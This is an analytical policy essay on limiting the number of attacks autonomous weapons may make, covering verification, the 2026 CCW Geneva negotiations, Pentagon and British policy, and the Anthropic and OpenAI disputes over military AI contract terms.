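War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that nuclear negotiators in 1963 could not agree on the intrusive checks needed to ban underground tests, so they signed a treaty that left those tests out. States negotiating about autonomous weapons might likewise agree to limit the munitions that large drones carry and leave software caps to each government.

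### Limits that nobody can verify

Critics can argue that a limit is worthless if rivals can't verify it. Altmann explains that mistrust undermines arms control because a state that secretly keeps forbidden weapons could defeat an honest one, which gives even honest states a reason to cheat. A US government commission on AI concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", although Altmann believes checks after the event would be enough.

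Gubrud and Altmann reply that states regularly respect some bans that have no verification system, such as those on expanding bullets, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. These examples are weaker than they look, because an army gives up little by doing without such weapons, while drones that keep attacking through jamming could decide a battle.

Armies also limit their weapons to protect their own forces, and they can do so without a rival verifying the limits. They lock the safety logic in fuzes so that shells do not explode too early, and the US Army put its Patriot batteries on standby after one shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

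The strength of this reply depends on how much a limit weakens the army that adopts it. Suppose a cap prevents faults that would do an army 10 points of harm a month and blocks useful attacks worth 6 points. If those values stay the same whatever the enemy does, the army gains by keeping the cap. But an enemy without a cap might attack so heavily that the blocked attacks would be worth 15 points. The army would then keep its cap only if it believed that the enemy had one too. Ground-attack drones that can return for a check are probably closer to the first case, and air defences to the second.

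Self-interest is also a weak protection for civilians on the other side. An army that adopts a cap because it distrusts its own software may raise the cap once the software stops hitting friendly vehicles, even if it still hits civilian tractors.

Imperfect checks could help by making violations riskier. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect the risk of being caught afterward to be enough to deter violations if states also use inspections and intelligence. That seems optimistic for a government that fears losing a war, since it may care little about being caught a year later. Kallenborn more modestly expects such checks to encourage responsible use and deter the worst violations.

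Better verification would not guarantee that a limit lasted, either. New START capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, which are far easier to count than a drone's attacks, but Fujimoto and Benz note that the treaty expired in February 2026.

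## Rules set by states, armed forces and AI companies

No treaty sets a general limit on how many attacks an autonomous weapon may make. States negotiating in Geneva had such a limit in their draft until the chair proposed removing it in the final week of the talks. Armed forces follow their own policies, and some companies that sell them AI add further conditions.

### The engagement clause in Geneva

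CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A group of government experts has since held most of the discussions. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

Early versions of the group's draft had no engagement cap. Article 36 (2025), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, quoted a clause on limiting the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation". By 18 December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had added "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems, the term diplomats use.)

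Two other clauses in the December draft would support a kill limit. Under one, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, which would stop it from raising its own cap. Under the other, states should make sure they could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself. A drone with no radio link could meet the second option by disarming itself when its flight time ran out.

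The draft said only that states "should" take these measures, and gave no numbers. A state could have met the wording by capping each drone at three attacks or at 500.

In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates on 1 September 2026 to keep the draft's list of restrictions, including the one on engagements. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had already offered a revision without it. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked for its return. The ICRC said Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had done the same that morning.

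One argument for cutting the number of engagements from the draft was that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway accepted this, but pointed out that the draft also listed target types, duration and area, which are parts of scale too. It argued that limiting engagements "before some kind of reauthorization is required" would keep a weapon's effects in line with what its commander intended at launch. This argument is very close to the case for an engagement cap followed by a check.

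Delegates also disagreed about whether any of the measures were compulsory. Israel wanted the draft to introduce the limits with "for example", and Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon needs all the measures, and that the draft was already flexible because it set no maximum area or time.

The chair circulated another draft on 3 September, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, and the group adopted its final report the next day. It is unclear from the debate whether the engagement count returned in those last hours, so the 2026 Geneva text is not reliable evidence that states have endorsed an engagement cap. A related safeguard seems to have lasted longer, since Türkiye stated its understanding of a paragraph on human-authorised mission parameters shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations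 transcript.

### Which weapons the 2026 Geneva text covers

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the adopted definition. It covers weapons and other components that, operating together, are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without a human operator intervening. The chair told delegates that the definition applies based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

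The definition excludes attacks in which people have chosen a specific target or group of targets. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that personnel had identified. A class of targets, from which the weapon itself selects, does not count as a specific group.

The eight loitering munitions sent to find self-propelled guns in a box on the map would therefore meet the definition, because "self-propelled guns" is a class. A CBU-105 dropped on a column of tanks that the aircrew had seen would probably not meet it, even though each of its 40 submunitions selects its own vehicle. Norway gave a similar example in an earlier debate, according to another United Nations transcript. It said that a convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road would be a specific group, but three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not.

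On this point the chair's reading is closer to the Pentagon's classification of the CBU-105 than to the ICRC's. It also leaves a gap in any future engagement cap, because a rule for weapons that meet the definition would not restrict an attack on one identified group, however many vehicles it contained.

Sari points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the parts that work together may change from one attack to the next, so people can't always say in advance which parts make up "the system". A cap of three attacks per system would allow ten networked drones 30 attacks in total if each drone counts as a system, but only three if the whole network counts as one.

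### Deletions in the last hours

A week after the adoption, Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had brought major changes "at last minute" and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text during the last 15 hours, in a closed meeting with the cameras off. Each country reportedly brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many people as other delegations. The diplomats reportedly removed a requirement that weapons be "predictable and reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement for human review before an attack on a target chosen by AI. Neither government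 answered the newspaper's questions.

Docherty's statement confirms that the draft still had language on predictability, reliability and ethics on 1 September. Israel wanted a shorter text, as did the United States and Russia, and had asked in open session to cut the clause on legal and ethical assessment to its first sentence. "Human review" may also overstate what was lost. Docherty described that part of the draft as providing for a chain of command in which a human could assess whether the weapon's use was lawful. An officer could make that assessment once for a whole mission, without looking at each target.

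Human Rights Watch regretted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but thought it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Two more years of drafting

The CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, had to decide on a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the 128 member states from starting treaty negotiations. The conference instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

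The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". It is one compared with earlier mandates, because the experts now have to draft an instrument and not just elements of one. But the states that oppose binding rules can still block them in 2028, and there is now no deadline to discourage them from doing so.

Support for a treaty is wide. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. These included 66 CCW members, just over half of the CCW's membership. During the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The November count used a looser criterion, so the increase in support may be smaller than it looks.

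Under a consensus rule, one state can block a treaty that 98 others support. The supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as other states did for cluster munitions, but the countries that build most of the weapons would probably not join.

### What states and the ICRC want

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria argued in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Panama stressed that without human control, a court may be unable to establish who is responsible for a war crime.

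The ICRC is on the same side, although its position on human control is more modest than its slogans suggest. It told the experts that humans must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It therefore wants states to ban the autonomous weapons that are hardest to control and limit the rest. It asked the group to restore wording that would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. After the review conference, it said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear negotiating mandate.

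The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2025 it objected that "human control" is a new term that IHL does not contain and that states interpret differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wanted the experts to detail the existing legal requirements and specific measures that help armies meet them. An engagement cap could be one such measure, so the American position leaves room for a cap as good practice.

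Russia told the September meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or bans. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form that control should take. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that discussing them outside the CCW would be counterproductive.

China said it supports the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. It has tried to keep the definition narrow. During the September talks it warned that one proposed phrase would cover many older weapons that are set off by their targets, some of a type in use since the First World War. In a 2022 working paper China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and one of the features it listed was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone that halts after three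 attacks would arguably lack that feature, so a kill limit could help exempt a weapon from China's proposed ban.

### Whether existing law is enough

Israel and Russia both hold that IHL already regulates autonomous weapons adequately. They are right that it applies, as the December draft also stated, and Russia is already bound by the rule against attacking civilians without a new treaty. The attack on the petrol station at Zaporizhzhia was already illegal unless the station was serving the military, and a state willing to order such an attack might also ignore a new protocol.

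General rules also adapt better to new technology. A treaty that capped every weapon at three engagements would stop an air defence system in the middle of a raid. If software one day distinguished civilians from fighters better than soldiers do, a low cap could push an army back to relying on soldiers' less accurate judgment.

States disagree about what existing law requires. Israel told the experts that international humanitarian law does not require a human determination each time an autonomous weapon is used, since design and planning can help ensure compliance. Norway objected to wording that might make a decision before activation sufficient, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change.

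Suppose the eight loitering munitions are allowed to search for two hours, and refugees take shelter beside the guns after the first hour. The officer's checks before launch might be enough under Israel's reading, but under Norway's the officer should be able to act on the new information. An army could follow either reading in good faith, and the refugees' safety would depend on which one it chose.

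Singapore raised the best objection to Norway's approach, which was that nobody could apply human judgement "throughout the operation" of an air defence system, because incoming threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires it, which does not mean constant control. For the loitering munitions, a pause after three attacks would give people one chance to do this, and a shorter flight would give them another.

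States have also added specific rules to general ones before. They banned blinding lasers in 1995 even though IHL already prohibited unnecessary suffering, and they set maximum failure rates for scattered mines even though it already prohibited indiscriminate attacks. The mine rules gave engineers a figure to design to, which the general prohibition could not provide.

The case for new rules is therefore stronger than the case against them, but it depends on what the rules contain. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text reflects only obligations a state already has. If every state may read a new instrument that way, the instrument will only restate the old disagreement. Requiring each army to set an engagement cap, at a number it chooses, would at least commit states to something they do not all do now.

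### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can differ between a ship's gun and a drone over a town. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack.

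Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The officials look at the legal review, the test results and the safeguards against failure. The deputy secretary of defense can waive their review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

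Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is based on the same reasoning as a high cap for air defence.

The directive's rule closest to a kill limit is that a weapon must stop or request operator input if it cannot finish its engagements within the intended time, area and other constraints. If a commander intends three attacks, a weapon built to this rule should stop or request input before a fourth. But if the commander sets no number, neither does the directive, and a drone that finishes each attack within the intended time and area may begin another.

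The Pentagon is revising the policy. Yu reports that President Donald Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons, and that no new version had appeared by late September. The Washington Post noted that the clauses deleted in Geneva resembled parts of the 2023 directive. American diplomats may have wanted to keep the Pentagon free to drop those parts, or they may have accepted them as policy but opposed them as international commitments. If the Pentagon publishes the new version, its text should show which explanation is right.

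The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. It aims for the command to start work by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported by DefenseScoop. The command could be well placed to set a kill limit for a whole fleet, which no single unit can do when the weapons are spread across several services. It could equally speed up the use of weapons that have no limit.

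### British policy

In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's defence ministry opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement. It accepts that people can provide this involvement by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand.

In Geneva the British delegation said that human mechanisms of control are "only one facet" of the controls a state may need, and that others apply to the weapon itself or to where and how an army uses it. A counter that blocks a weapon's fourth attack would be a control on the weapon itself. So British policy allows an engagement cap to count as part of human control but, like the American directive, does not require one. It would also allow an officer to rely only on limits to where and how long the weapon operates.

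### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can also set conditions on its use. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude model the military was already using on classified networks, refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

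Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to a company dictating the terms of military decisions. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems.

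The Pentagon had a serious point about authority. Elected governments answer for how they fight, and troops could be in danger if a supplier withdrew a tool during an operation. But a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can buy from another without treating the first as a potential saboteur. If the Pentagon really had no interest in the two uses, Anthropic's conditions would also have restricted it little in the short term, though accepting them would have meant giving up the principle that the law is the only limit on how it uses AI.

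Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law. It gave more weight to the military's control over its own suppliers during a war than to Anthropic's financial losses. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets.

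### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's decision. The contract language it published allows all lawful uses and bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

The clause prohibits an attack only if the law or Directive 3000.09 requires a human to control it. The directive requires an appropriate level of human judgement, which can mean an officer's decision before launch. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a weaker directive should not loosen the clause, though it would still prohibit only what the 2023 version did.

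OpenAI's other safeguard is probably stronger, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the word "control". The company says it supplies the models only through the cloud, with its own safety software running, and does not install them on devices in the field. A drone whose radio link is jammed could not reach the cloud, so it could not use OpenAI's model to pick a target.

### How a contract condition differs from a kill limit

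A supplier that sets conditions on military use relies on the customer's promise to follow them. If the army breaks that promise, the supplier can complain, sue or stop serving it, but only if it finds out, and on a classified network it may never find out. Government lawyers warned the court in California that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once the model was running on the military's systems. If Anthropic is right, it also could not have stopped an attack that broke its condition.

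A runtime monitor blocks the fourth attack even if no one is watching, but it contains no record of who agreed to what, and the army that owns the drone can replace the monitor.

Anthropic's condition restricts who selects the target, while an engagement cap limits how many attacks follow. A drone that picked its own targets and stopped after three attacks, as its cap required, would still break Anthropic's condition. A headquarters that used Claude to help prepare 1,000 strikes in a day would break neither rule if an officer approved each strike.

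A company's contract conditions apply only to the products it sells. The detectors on small drones are mostly compact image models that an army or a local manufacturer can train. Even if every large AI company adopted Anthropic's terms, the eight loitering munitions could therefore still be used as before. The Pentagon's quick agreement with OpenAI also showed how easily a customer can find another supplier.

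A contract could still help build a limit into a weapon. A company that makes drones or their control software could agree to deliver them only with a locked counter that allows three attacks, and to repair or update them only while the counter stays in place. The customer would then have to break the contract and alter the hardware to get a fourth attack. Governments that buy weapons could put the same requirement in their own orders without an agreement in Geneva.
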